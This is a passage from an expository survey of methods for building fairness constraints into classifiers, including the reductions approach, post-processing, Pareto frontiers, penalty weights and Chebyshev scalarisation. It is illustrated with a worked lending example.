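Solving that problem exactly is too hard, so Donini and colleagues apply the constraint to the raw score instead of the yes-or-no decision. With zero slack, repayers in the two groups must then have the same average score. For a linear classifier, this constrains the relative weights of the features. If the average repayer in A earns $10,000 more than the average repayer in B and has spent two fewer years in their current job, then two years in a job must add exactly as much to the score as $10,000 of income, whichever predicts repayment better.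 Donini and colleagues also show that the gap in true positive rates is at most the gap in average scores plus a term Δ, which measures how far repayers' average scores differ from their average decisions (coded as +1 and −1). A lender can calculate Δ from its own data to check whether the substitution is accurate. Their method beat earlier ones on four of five data sets and was competitive on the fifth.

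*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) treats the constraints of Zafar and Donini as the same linear relaxation, since both replace the decision with the score. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) had derived Zafar's constraint differently, by bounding the step function from above with a straight line and constraining the line. A straight line fits a step badly. In an example from *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), the best classifier under Zafar's approximation was close to one with all its weights at zero, which is fair only because it ignores the features. A tighter convex approximation gave a better trade-off. Solving the exact problem, however, tended to produce classifiers that put many people almost on the decision boundary. Small changes in the data could change the decisions for those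 people, so a classifier that met parity in training could fail it on new applicants.

### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the true rates in the constraint. Its method replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary classification problems on reweighted data, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

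The constraints must take the form *M* μ(*h*) ≤ *c*. Each entry of the vector μ(*h*) is an average over the people in some category, such as the selection rate in group A. The matrix *M* combines these averages, and *c* sets the allowed slack. Demographic parity for two groups takes four inequalities, because each group's selection rate may be at most *c* above the overall rate and at most *c* below it. Equalized odds takes eight, four among repayers and four among defaulters. The categories may depend on features, group and outcome, but not on the classifier's decisions, so this form excludes predictive parity.

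The method searches over randomised classifiers, which are probability distributions *Q* over the family. The error and selection rates of a mixture are weighted averages of its members' rates, so the problem is linear in the probabilities, which removes the difficulty with convexity. A mixture can also do better than any single member that meets the constraint. Suppose the lender must use one cut-off for everybody, so that it can lend to nobody, the top band, the top two bands or everyone, and the two selection rates may differ by at most 0.1. Only lending to nobody and lending to everyone comply, and the better of these earns 18. Choosing between the "top two bands" rule and the "everyone" rule with equal probability for each applicant gives a gap of 0.1 and earns 42.

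To find the best mixture, Agarwal and colleagues write the Lagrangian

*L*(*Q*, λ) = error(*Q*) + λ · (*M* μ(*Q*) − *c*),

with one multiplier λ, zero or positive, for each inequality and a cap *B* on their sum. They treat it as a game between two players. The classifier player chooses *Q* to make *L* small, and the multiplier player chooses λ to make it large, which means putting weight on the constraint that *Q* violates most. At the equilibrium neither player gains by changing its choice, and if *B* is large enough, *Q* solves the constrained problem.

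Given the multipliers, the classifier player has to solve a problem in which each past applicant has one cost for a no and another for a yes. For demographic parity the costs are

- no: 1 if the applicant repaid, otherwise 0;
- yes: 1 if the applicant defaulted, otherwise 0, plus λ<sub>*a*</sub>/*p*<sub>*a*</sub> − (sum of λ over all groups).

Here *a* is the applicant's group, *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is that group's share of the data, and λ<sub>*a*</sub> is the difference between the multipliers on its two inequalities. The added term is a charge on each yes in one group and a subsidy in the other, as in the derivation of the parity rule. A learning algorithm can handle these costs by giving each applicant a weight equal to the difference between the two costs, and a label for the cheaper answer. With groups of equal size, a charge of 0.4 in A and a subsidy of 0.4 in B give these weights:

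| Past applicant | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | no |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |

If the family of classifiers is flexible and can use the group label, the best classifier on these data approves people in A when 0.6*p* > 1.4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.7, and people in B when *p* > 0.3. These are the parity rule's cut-offs. If the family can't use the label, the weights still push the classifier towards features that are common among B's repayers.

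The full algorithm, called exponentiated gradient, is a loop.

1. Start with equal multipliers. The charges then cancel out, so the first classifier is the unconstrained one.
2. Train a classifier on the data with the current weights.
3. Measure how far that classifier violates each inequality. Add the violation, times a step size, to a running total θ for that inequality, and set its multiplier to *B* × e<sup>θ</sup> / (1 + sum of e<sup>θ</sup> over all inequalities). The sum of the multipliers then always stays below *B*.
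4. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from the average of its choices so far. Otherwise return to step 2.

The output is an equal mixture of the classifiers trained in all rounds. In the loan example with zero slack, the first classifier approves the top two bands and leaves a gap of 0.2. The charge in A rises until it passes 0.2, and the learning algorithm then drops A's middle band. The gap is now zero, so the charge stops changing and every later round adds another copy of the parity rule to the mixture. With a single cut-off for everybody and a slack of 0.1, the charge never settles. The best response is to approve the top two bands when the charge is below 2.4 per loan, and everyone when it is above. The rounds switch between these two rules, and their average approaches the even lottery.

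### What the theorem guarantees

Let *Q̂* be the mixture that the algorithm returns, and let *Q\** be the mixture from the same family with the lowest true error among those that satisfy the constraints. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

- error(*Q̂*) ≤ error(*Q\**) + a term of order *n*<sup>−α</sup>;
- for each inequality, the left-hand side exceeds its slack by at most a sum of terms of order *n*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>−α</sup>.

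Here *n* is the number of training examples and *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number in the *j*-th category. The exponent α is 1/2 for most families, and "order" leaves out constants and logarithms. The error is therefore close to the best that the family allows, and gets closer as *n* grows. The bound on the constraint violation depends on the size of each group. Under demographic parity, if one group has a hundredth as many members as another, its bound is about ten times as loose. Under equalized odds, the bound depends on the numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group, which can be much smaller than the group.

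The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for every set of weights. Real algorithms minimise a smooth loss as a stand-in for accuracy and only get close to the best classifier. The loop still measures the fairness violations with the true rates.

To get a deterministic classifier instead of a randomized one, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one classifier for each point on a grid of penalty weights and choosing among the results. With two groups, the grid for demographic parity has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they considered too computationally demanding to search.

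They tested the main algorithm on four data sets, training on three quarters of each and testing on the rest. The underlying learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees.

| Data set | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American census records | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex; in a second test, sex and race |
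| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| American law students | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Holding a prestigious occupation | Sex |

The three baselines were post-processing and two older methods of altering the training data. Reweighting gives some examples more weight so that group and outcome become independent. Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the decision boundary. The reductions approach generally matched or beat all three. Relabelling often gave dominated classifiers, and reweighting often left a large gap. Post-processing removed the gap almost entirely but sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach at a similar gap. Nearly all the methods could shrink the gap with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger in the Dutch data. The grid search did almost as well on the test data as the full algorithm.

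### Neural networks and predictive parity

Neural networks are trained with gradients, so the difficulty with step functions returns when a network is the learner in the game. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, noticed that only the classifier player needs the constraint's gradient, because the multiplier player needs only the size of the violation, which can be counted directly. They therefore give the classifier player a smooth proxy that never understates the violation, and let the multiplier player respond to the true rates.

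Because the two players no longer have opposite goals, the game is harder to solve, and Cotter and colleagues use a weaker kind of equilibrium. They prove that the resulting mixture approximately satisfies the true constraints and that its error is close to that of the best classifier satisfying the stricter proxy constraints. The accuracy guarantee is therefore no better than if both players had used the proxy. In practice, the method can find rules that the proxy would forbid, and Cotter and colleagues report that it can achieve higher accuracy while still meeting the constraints. The theorem also assumes that the classifier player can nearly minimise its objective, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

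It is impractical to store all the thousands of classifiers that a long training run produces, but the lottery doesn't need them all. Choosing the best mixture is a linear programme, and with *m* constraints its solution needs at most *m* + 1 classifiers. With one active constraint, as in the single cut-off example, two are enough.

Cotter and colleagues also warn that the wording of constraints matters. If a constraint caps each group's false positive rate at 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the cap by producing more false positives overall.

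Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, dealt with predictive parity, which is not a weighted sum over people until someone fixes a target value. A requirement that the predictive value be at least 0.75 is the same as

sum over the group of *d* × (*p* − 0.75) ≥ 0,

which is a weighted sum of decisions, like the constraints for demographic parity. In group B of the loan example, each top-band loan adds 0.15 to this sum and each middle-band loan subtracts 0.15, so the lender may make no more middle-band loans than top-band ones. It makes 20 of each, ten loans fewer than before, and its total utility falls from 66 to 64. To approximate parity between groups, Celis and colleagues require every group's predictive value to lie in the same narrow range, solve the linear problem for that range, and repeat for other ranges. They describe theirs as the first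 framework to handle predictive parity with a provable guarantee. The guarantee covers all possible classifiers, with no restriction to a family, but the theory assumes that the decision-maker can look up the probability of any event.

### In-processing against post-processing

Many papers after 2016 reported that in-processing beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, attribute this to two flaws in the comparisons. Researchers usually ran post-processing at zero slack, while the in-processing method left some gap between groups, which made it more accurate. The in-processing method also often started from a better underlying model, so it would have been more accurate even without a constraint. Hardt co-authored the 2016 paper that introduced the post-processing method, so he has a stake in the answer, but he and Cruz published their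 code and results for every model.

They corrected the first flaw with a linear programme that finds the best group cut-offs for any slack. For the second they used a procedure they call unprocessing. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a model trained for fairness is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05, so neither dominates the other. Unprocessing takes the fairness-trained model's scores and chooses the group cut-offs that make it most accurate, ignoring the gap. If it then reaches only 79%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's, and one would expect the ordinary model, with cut-offs chosen for a gap of 0.05, to do at least as well as the fairness-trained one.

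Cruz and Hardt's main experiment used five prediction tasks from a large US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and the four largest racial groups. On each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 versions of each of 20 methods. The methods included the two forms of the reductions approach, a boosting algorithm with built-in fairness constraints, two ways of altering the data and four ordinary learners. Further tests on two racial groups and on a medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models. On each task they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and adjusted its cut-offs to meet equalized odds at every level of slack in steps of 0.01. On held-out data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the 95% confidence intervals.

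Ordinary gradient boosting produced the most accurate scores on two of the five census tasks, and gradient boosting combined with a fairness method did so on the other three. The fairness method must have helped on those three by improving the scores themselves, because Cruz and Hardt had removed the effect of the constraint before choosing among the scores. The exponentiated-gradient algorithm took about ten times as long to fit as the model it was built on. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS, which Agarwal and colleagues had used, because other researchers had found serious flaws in how the data were collected.

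These results are consistent with the theoretical work from 2017 that showed post-processing can miss the best rule. For example, suppose groups A and B are equally large, half of each group repays, and the classifier may use only one of two features. The first feature classifies 95% of repayers and 95% of defaulters correctly in A, but only 75% of each in B. The second classifies 80% of each correctly in both groups. Ordinary training picks the first feature, which is 85% accurate overall. To meet equalized odds, post-processing must make decisions for A as inaccurate as those for B, which lowers overall accuracy to 75%. Training under the constraint picks the second feature and achieves 80%.

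The disadvantage disappears if the score accurately estimates the probability of success from both features and the group label, because post-processing can then find a rule at least as good as one using the second feature alone. The comparison therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. Gradient boosting on census tables probably comes close to the true probabilities, as Cruz and Hardt suggest, but they did not test images or text, where a model may fall further short.

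Post-processing also requires each applicant's group at decision time, which the methods of Zafar and Agarwal do not. This matters where the law forbids a lender to use group membership or where applicants have not disclosed it. For a lender that knows each applicant's group, may use it and has good tabular data, the evidence favours post-processing, which is simpler.

A June 2026 comparison by Sakata and Fukuchi is less favourable to post-processing, though it studied the gap in selection rates, whereas Cruz and Hardt studied equalized odds. Sakata and Fukuchi agree that in-processing is less practical because each new level of slack requires retraining the whole model, while post-processing needs only a quick search through the stored scores to find new cut-offs. But they report that post-processing often loses a lot of accuracy. They prove that it gains more from a relaxed constraint when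 people's features lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, so they train the model to arrange the features that way before setting any cut-offs. On real data, this method consistently beat ordinary post-processing and was competitive with in-processing, without retraining for each new level of slack.

### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems compare a classifier only with others in its family. In the single cut-off example, the even lottery was the best mixture available and earned the lender 42. With group-specific cut-offs, the lender could earn 64 within the same slack by refusing ten people from A's middle band. An algorithm restricted to a single cut-off would return the rule worth 42 and still satisfy the theorems' guarantee.

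Constraining one fairness measure can also make others worse. The parity rule in the loan example closes the gap in selection rates but widens the gap in predictive value from 0.09 to 0.18, because A's approved applicants now all come from the top band. Adding constraints for conflicting standards does not help, and Agarwal and colleagues note that doing so makes the guarantees of their method vacuous.

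All the sampling bounds assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data. A lender's records violate this assumption because they show repayment only for people it approved. A recession, or a marketing campaign that brings in different applicants, would also violate it.

Large models can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data, even from the same population. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities and found that equalized odds worsened on new pictures by more than ten times as much as accuracy did. Part of the reason is that a model with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly. Its error rates are then zero in all groups, so it meets equalized odds and the constraint has no effect on training. Small groups are affected most, since their error rates on new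 data are the least certain. Deng and colleagues propose keeping the decision boundary further from the training examples of small groups, and they report that this improves fairness on new data.

The guarantees for a randomised classifier hold on average over its random draws. If the lender makes a new draw for each applicant, the selection gap over many applicants will be close to 0.1. If it draws once and keeps the result, the gap will be either 0.2 or zero, and no theorem determines which. With a new draw each time, however, two identical applicants can get different answers, and a refused applicant in the bottom band has a reason to apply again. A fixed rule avoids these problems, but Cotter and colleagues point out that the fixed rules their method can produce have no guarantees.

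## Slack constraints, penalties and the whole frontier

A fairness constraint can reach the whole performance-fairness frontier if the decision-maker solves the constrained problem exactly and can vary the slack. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, warn that a classifier trained under a fairness constraint may not be Pareto optimal. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The fairness-accuracy Pareto front*, argue that almost all methods that build fairness into training can reach only part of the frontier. Both criticisms are too broad, though they are right about some methods that add the fairness gap to the objective with a fixed weight, and about some approximations.

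### A constraint with a varied slack

*U(d)* is the utility of a rule *d*, and *F(d)* is its fairness score, where lower is fairer. The constrained problem with slack *s* is to find the rule with the highest *U* among those with *F* ≤ *s*.

Every rule on the frontier solves one of these problems. If *d* is an undominated rule and the slack is set to *F(d)*, then *d* just meets the constraint. Any other rule that met the constraint and had higher utility would be at least as fair as *d*, so it would dominate *d*. Since *d* is undominated, no such rule exists.

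Conversely, every solution is on the frontier if the decision-maker breaks ties in favour of the smaller gap. Let *d* be the solution at slack *s*, and suppose some rule *e* dominates it. Then *F(e)* ≤ *F(d)* ≤ *s*, so *e* also meets the constraint. Its utility is at least that of *d*, and cannot be higher because *d* has the highest utility of any rule that does. So *e* has the same utility and a smaller gap, and the decision-maker would have chosen *e* over *d*.

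Ties do occur, for example if ten people in A's bottom band had a success probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Lending to them would earn nothing on average, so the lender would make 66 with or without them. With a slack of 0.30, both choices would solve the constrained problem, but lending to the ten would widen the gap from 0.20 to 0.30.

The proof holds for any shape of frontier, type of classifier or fairness score. Engineers call varying the slack the ε-constraint method. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, caution that it can be hard to choose a range of slacks without knowing where the frontier lies. Here the range is easy to find, because it runs from zero to the gap of the unconstrained rule. With several fairness scores, the decision-maker needs a slack for each, so trying ten levels on each of three scores means solving 1,000 problems.

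In the loan example, the range runs from 0 to 0.20.

| Slack in selection rates | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 50 | 64 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 62 |

Each loan the lender gives up in A's middle band costs it 0.2 and narrows the gap by one percentage point, so the frontier is a straight line between the original rule and the parity rule. Solving the problem at a given slack finds one point on this line, and the lender can trace the whole line by varying the slack.

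A well-known example of slack comes from American regulators. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate in hiring as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the same test applied to the lender, its original rule would fail, since 50/70 is about 0.71. To pass with the least loss of utility, the lender would keep B's 50 loans and cut A's to 62.5, approving 62 people and tossing a coin for one more. Utility would then be 64.5.

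The four-fifths rule limits a ratio rather than a difference, but the proof still applies if the fairness score is the shortfall of the ratio from 1 and the slack is 0.20. The resulting rule also lies on the straight line above, at a gap of 0.125. If the lender solved only this problem, it would not learn that full parity costs a further 2.5 or that dropping the test would gain it 1.5.

### Penalties with a fixed weight

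Many training methods use a penalty instead of a constraint. They choose the classifier that minimises

error + *w* × gap,

where *w* is a weight that the developer sets in advance. This is a weighted sum of the two goals, also known as linear scalarisation. If *w* is positive, the minimiser is always undominated, because any classifier that dominated it would have a lower total.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the standard theorem that each undominated outcome is optimal under some weighting if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Without convexity, parts of the frontier may not be optimal under any weighting.

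Suppose a bank has to choose one of three deterministic classifiers. The accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, the middle one has 0.16 and 0.18, and the fair one has 0.20 and 0.05. None dominates another. Their penalised totals are as follows.

| Classifier | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | **0.160** | **0.220** | 0.280 |
| Middle | 0.196 | 0.232 | 0.268 |
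| Fair | 0.210 | **0.220** | **0.230** |

No value of *w* selects the middle classifier, because it beats the accurate one only when *w* is above 0.5 and the fair one only when *w* is below about 0.31. A constraint that caps the gap at 0.20 does select it, because the accurate classifier exceeds the cap and the fair one makes more errors.

On a chart of error against gap, outcomes with the same total lie on a straight line. The penalty method moves that line towards the origin and selects the last available outcome it touches. The line joining the other two classifiers passes between the middle one and the origin, so the method always selects one of those two. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the usual terms: an undominated outcome is *supported* if some weighted sum selects it and *unsupported* if none does.

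Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which almost the entire frontier is unsupported. The task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below some level, say 0.5. The answer is *x* = π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87. The penalty method instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. When *c* is below 1 it returns π/2, which violates the constraint, and when *c* is above 1 it returns 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary and gives the largest cosine in the range. Setting *c* to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, here about 0.58, does not help, because π/6 then maximises the penalised objective.

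### Why lotteries make the frontier convex

The middle classifier is undominated only because the bank has to use the same classifier for every applicant. Suppose it could instead choose at random for each applicant, using the accurate classifier with probability 0.4 and the fair one with probability 0.6. The error would be 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the gap would be at most 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, or smaller if the two classifiers favour different groups. This randomized rule has the same error as the middle classifier and a smaller gap, so it dominates the middle classifier.

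The bank can likewise reach every point on the line between any two rules by changing the odds of using each, so the attainable set is convex and has no unsupported Pareto-optimal rules. This holds for fairness gaps that are weighted sums over people, such as gaps in selection rates or true positive rates, but not in general for gaps in predictive value.

If the bank can use any rule based on success probability and group, it usually doesn't need a lottery. Zeng and colleagues show that, when success probabilities are spread smoothly, the group-threshold rules from the Lagrangian derivation trace out the whole frontier as the multiplier moves from zero to the value that gives exact parity. Any other undominated classifier has the same error and gap as one of these rules. The paper also proves that the frontier is convex for every fairness gap that is a weighted sum over people, so each further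 cut of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

Diminishing returns of this kind also appear in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), in which Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues estimated the frontier between user engagement and content quality for 39,817 YouTube videos. They scored quality by how unlikely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the frontier, raising quality by 0.3% required giving up 5.2% of engagement.

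On a convex frontier, penalties and constraints lead to the same rules. Sharma and colleagues prove that every classifier on the frontier minimises error plus some weight times the gap, by drawing a tangent line to the convex set at that classifier's point. They also show that, for demographic parity with error measured as a rate, no weight above the larger group's share of the population is needed. In the loan example that share is one half, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 on each loan in A, enough to refuse everyone in that group. Sharma and colleagues use this limit to search for the frontier by repeatedly halving an interval of weights.

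Rolf and colleagues find a similar match for a lender that maximises profit under demographic parity. Each level of slack corresponds to some weighting of profit against a "welfare" score, which is positive for members of the group the constraint favours and negative for members of the other. In the loan example, the score could be +1 for each loan in B and −1 for each loan in A. This score only restates the constraint and does not measure whether the loans benefit the borrowers.

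Even so, a penalty can be awkward when a convex frontier has a flat stretch, as the lender's does. With a charge below 0.2 per loan in A, the lender keeps its original rule, and with a charge slightly above 0.2 it moves straight to full parity. At exactly 0.2, all the rules on the flat stretch tie. So no weight singles out the rule with a gap of 0.10, although the constraint finds it directly. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives a general example of a straight frontier, where a weighted sum selects the interior points at only one weight, and selects them all together.

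The frontier is most likely to have dents when the decision-maker has limited its options, such as to a few finished models, neural networks of one design, or rules that treat identical applicants identically. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for a dent at the required level means knowing the frontier there, and finding it means solving the constrained problem anyway.

### The Chebyshev method

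Another way to reach unsupported rules is to change how the two goals are combined. The Chebyshev method starts from an ideal point, which pairs the lowest error of any available rule with the lowest gap of any available rule. These usually come from different rules. The method measures how far each rule falls short of the ideal on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and chooses the rule whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest.

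For the three classifiers, the ideal is an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.05. If error counts twice as much as the gap, the results are:

| Classifier | Shortfall in error | Shortfall in gap | Larger weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fair | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

The middle classifier now wins whenever the weight on error is between 1.3 and about 4.2 times the weight on the gap.

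Any undominated rule that falls short on both goals is optimal for some choice of weights. If each goal's weight is one divided by the rule's shortfall on that goal, both weighted shortfalls equal 1. A rule with a better result would need both weighted shortfalls below 1. It would then be closer to the ideal on both goals and would dominate the original rule, which is impossible.

Like the constraint, the Chebyshev method needs a tie-break. Under the same weights, a fourth classifier with an error of 0.165 and a gap of 0.18 would tie with the middle classifier, because the larger of its two weighted shortfalls is also 0.13, even though the middle classifier dominates it. Wei and Niethammer acknowledge that some Chebyshev solutions are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other rule beats them on both goals, though one may beat them on one goal and match them on the other.

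In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove such solutions with a second step that picks, among the tied rules, the one with the smallest sum of the two scores. They criticise Viviano and Bradic for using weighted averages, which can miss policies where the frontier is not convex. Their own frontier is unusual because both of its goals are fairness measures. One is whether similar people in different groups get the same decision, and the other is whether they get the same outcome. Outcomes can differ when, for example, some people admitted to a training programme lack transport to attend it. They then choose the policy on this frontier that has the highest value to the decision-maker. On data from motor insurance and entrepreneurship training, their method was fairer on both measures than the alternatives, with a modest loss of revenue.

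However, this order of steps can exclude policies that perform much better. Bian and colleagues prove that if a policy is perfectly fair on both measures, it is the only such policy, so the frontier shrinks to that one policy. The method then selects it even if a slightly less fair policy would perform far better. A performance-fairness frontier would include both.

*SURF* (2026) compares weighted sums with the Chebyshev method on two non-convex curves, one of them the quarter circle from Ramirez and colleagues' example. With evenly spaced weights, the weighted sums found only the two ends of each curve, while the Chebyshev method found 16 separate points. Both curves have known formulas, so the comparison shows what the methods can reach when the optimisation is nearly perfect, though training a neural network is much less exact.

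The goals also need to be on comparable scales for the weights to work as intended. *MESD* (2026), a study of whether a model's explanations are equally reliable across subgroups, uses Chebyshev weights on predictive performance, demographic parity and explanation quality to choose among credit models already found by a separate search. Moving weight away from performance cut the chosen model's selection gap from about 0.11 to 0.02, with little change in how well it ranked borrowers. But putting half the weight on explanations gave the worst explanation score, about 0.0007 compared with 0.0001. This may be because these scores are so small that they are rarely the largest weighted shortfall, whatever their weight.

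### Do existing methods have the limits of weighted sums?

Wei and Niethammer argue that popular fairness methods cannot reach unsupported rules because these methods minimise error plus a weight times unfairness, which is a weighted sum. This is correct for methods of that form. But Wei and Niethammer treat penalties and constraints as the same thing, and several of the methods they cite work differently.

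Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions until they meet the fairness standard, without using a penalty weight. Zafar and colleagues constrain the covariance between score and group to stay within a chosen slack. Their loss and constraint set are both convex, so a penalty version would trace the same trade-off curve.

The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues does use penalty weights, but it adjusts them until the constraint holds and returns a set of classifiers to choose from at random, with a probability for each. With the three classifiers above and a slack of 0.20, the best such mix uses the accurate classifier 60% of the time and the fair one 40% of the time. Its error is 0.14, lower than the middle classifier's 0.16. The criticism does apply to their grid search, which keeps each weight fixed, so the middle classifier would never be a candidate.

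Adversarial training is also open to this criticism. It trains a second network to predict people's group from the classifier's scores, and rewards the classifier for making that prediction harder. In the version Wei and Niethammer tested, a fixed weight sets the size of this reward.

Their experiments cover three tasks: predicting income from census records with fairness by sex, the same prediction with fairness by race, and predicting reoffending with fairness by race. For each task they split the data in half at random 100 times and trained 15 networks with different Chebyshev weights on each split, or 1,500 per task. They measured fairness by the estimated causal effect of the protected attribute on the model's predictions, among people who could plausibly belong to either group. During training they applied this measure to either the network's last hidden layer or all of its hidden layers.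 They then discarded the dominated networks and counted the rest.

| Method | Census, sex | Census, race | Reoffending, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

These counts are weak evidence for the Chebyshev method. It was compared only with adversarial training, which does not optimize any particular fairness measure, whereas the Chebyshev networks were trained on a version of the measure used to evaluate them. Wei and Niethammer did not train networks on a weighted sum of the same two goals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the Chebyshev formula from that of training on the fairness measure. The counts also do not show quality, since 44 undominated networks may lie close together, and a single network from another method could dominate them all.

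Wei and Niethammer report that the Chebyshev method often produced dominated networks, probably because no one can train a deep network to the exact optimum. Many different weights gave nearly identical results. They also found it crucial to rescale the two goals before weighting them, which required extra training runs to find each goal's range.

Kamani and colleagues' claim that constrained methods may return dominated rules is wrong for exact solutions, apart from ties, but more plausible for what the software returns. Donini and colleagues, whom they name, replace the constraint on decisions with one on average scores, and the best classifier under the substitute can be dominated under the original. Kamani and colleagues instead treat accuracy and fairness as two objectives and move the model in directions that improve both. But they too use a substitute, replacing the gap in true positive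 rates with a difference in average losses, although they say that their method relaxes nothing. For neural networks, they guarantee only that the method approaches a point where no small step improves every objective, and a distant model could still dominate it.

### Tuning a weight or stating a limit

Constraints and penalties also differ in how much work they take and how easily outsiders can check them. A penalty weight sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in the gap, so the developer learns the resulting gap only after training. Ramirez and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a neural network had to work with half its parameters switched off. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Every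 weight they tried either left the average below 70% or pushed it higher than necessary, which reduced accuracy. Adjusting the weight during training brought the average to 70% across a wide range of settings.

A stated limit is also easier to enforce than a penalty weight. If a bank promises a gap of at most 0.05, an auditor can measure the gap and check whether the bank kept its promise. If the bank reports a penalty weight of 0.3, the auditor has no limit to compare with the measured gap, and a later cut to 0.2 can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit goals the developer is willing to trade off.

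Constrained problems can be hard to solve, though. In the cosine example, adjusting the weight during training found the right answer at every level Ramirez and colleagues tested, but only when the control rule damped the adjustments enough. Otherwise the weight can overshoot and swing back, much as training switched between two rules in the single cut-off example. A lottery can average out the swings, but a bank that needs one fixed neural network can't use one. Every undominated network corresponds to some slack, but the bank has no guarantee that training will find that network.

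## What a single parity constraint leaves out

A parity constraint with zero slack permits only rules that completely close one chosen gap. A rule it excludes can still be good. It may narrow the gap without closing it, or serve another idea of fairness, such as raising the position of the worst-off group. It may also be a type of rule the search never covered, for instance because the method tried only cut-offs that accept everyone above them.

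### Rules that other ideas of fairness favour

In the loan example, the lender could close half the gap by refusing ten people in A's middle band. It could also keep its 70 loans in A and lend to ten more people in B, chosen by lottery from the 50 in B's bottom band.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility | Selection gap | Selection rate of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
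| Original rule | 70 | 50 | 66 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Half the gap closed | 60 | 50 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Full parity | 50 | 50 | 62 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ten more loans in B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A lender that insists on exact parity misses the rule that closes half the gap, but it can find it by raising the slack to 0.10. No amount of slack leads to the rule that makes ten more loans in B. That rule has the same 0.10 gap as the half-gap rule and earns 4 less, so it is dominated if fairness means a small gap. It is also the only rule in the table that gives anyone in B a loan they would not otherwise get. If fairness means a high selection rate for the worse-off group, no rule dominates it, because any rule that brings both groups to 0.60 costs the lender at least 6. By that standard the original rule dominates full parity, since both give the worse-off group a rate of 0.50 and the original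 earns more.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, point out that the usual group measures all demand equality, although philosophers have proposed several other patterns for a just distribution. They take the average benefit to each group and write out what four of these patterns require of it:

- equality: the gap between the groups' averages should be zero;
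- maximin: the average of the worst-off group should be as high as possible;
- priority: *k* × (average of the worst-off group) + (average of the better-off group) should be as high as possible, with *k* greater than 1;
- a sufficient minimum: every group's average should reach some level *t*.

Suppose the selection rate measures benefit and *k* is 2. The priority score is then 1.7 for the original rule, 1.5 for full parity and 1.9 for the rule with ten more loans in B. If *t* is 0.55, that last rule is the only one in the table that passes. The lender could pass and give up less utility by making 55 loans in B, which would leave it with a utility of 63.

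### Separate stakes for the decision-maker and the person

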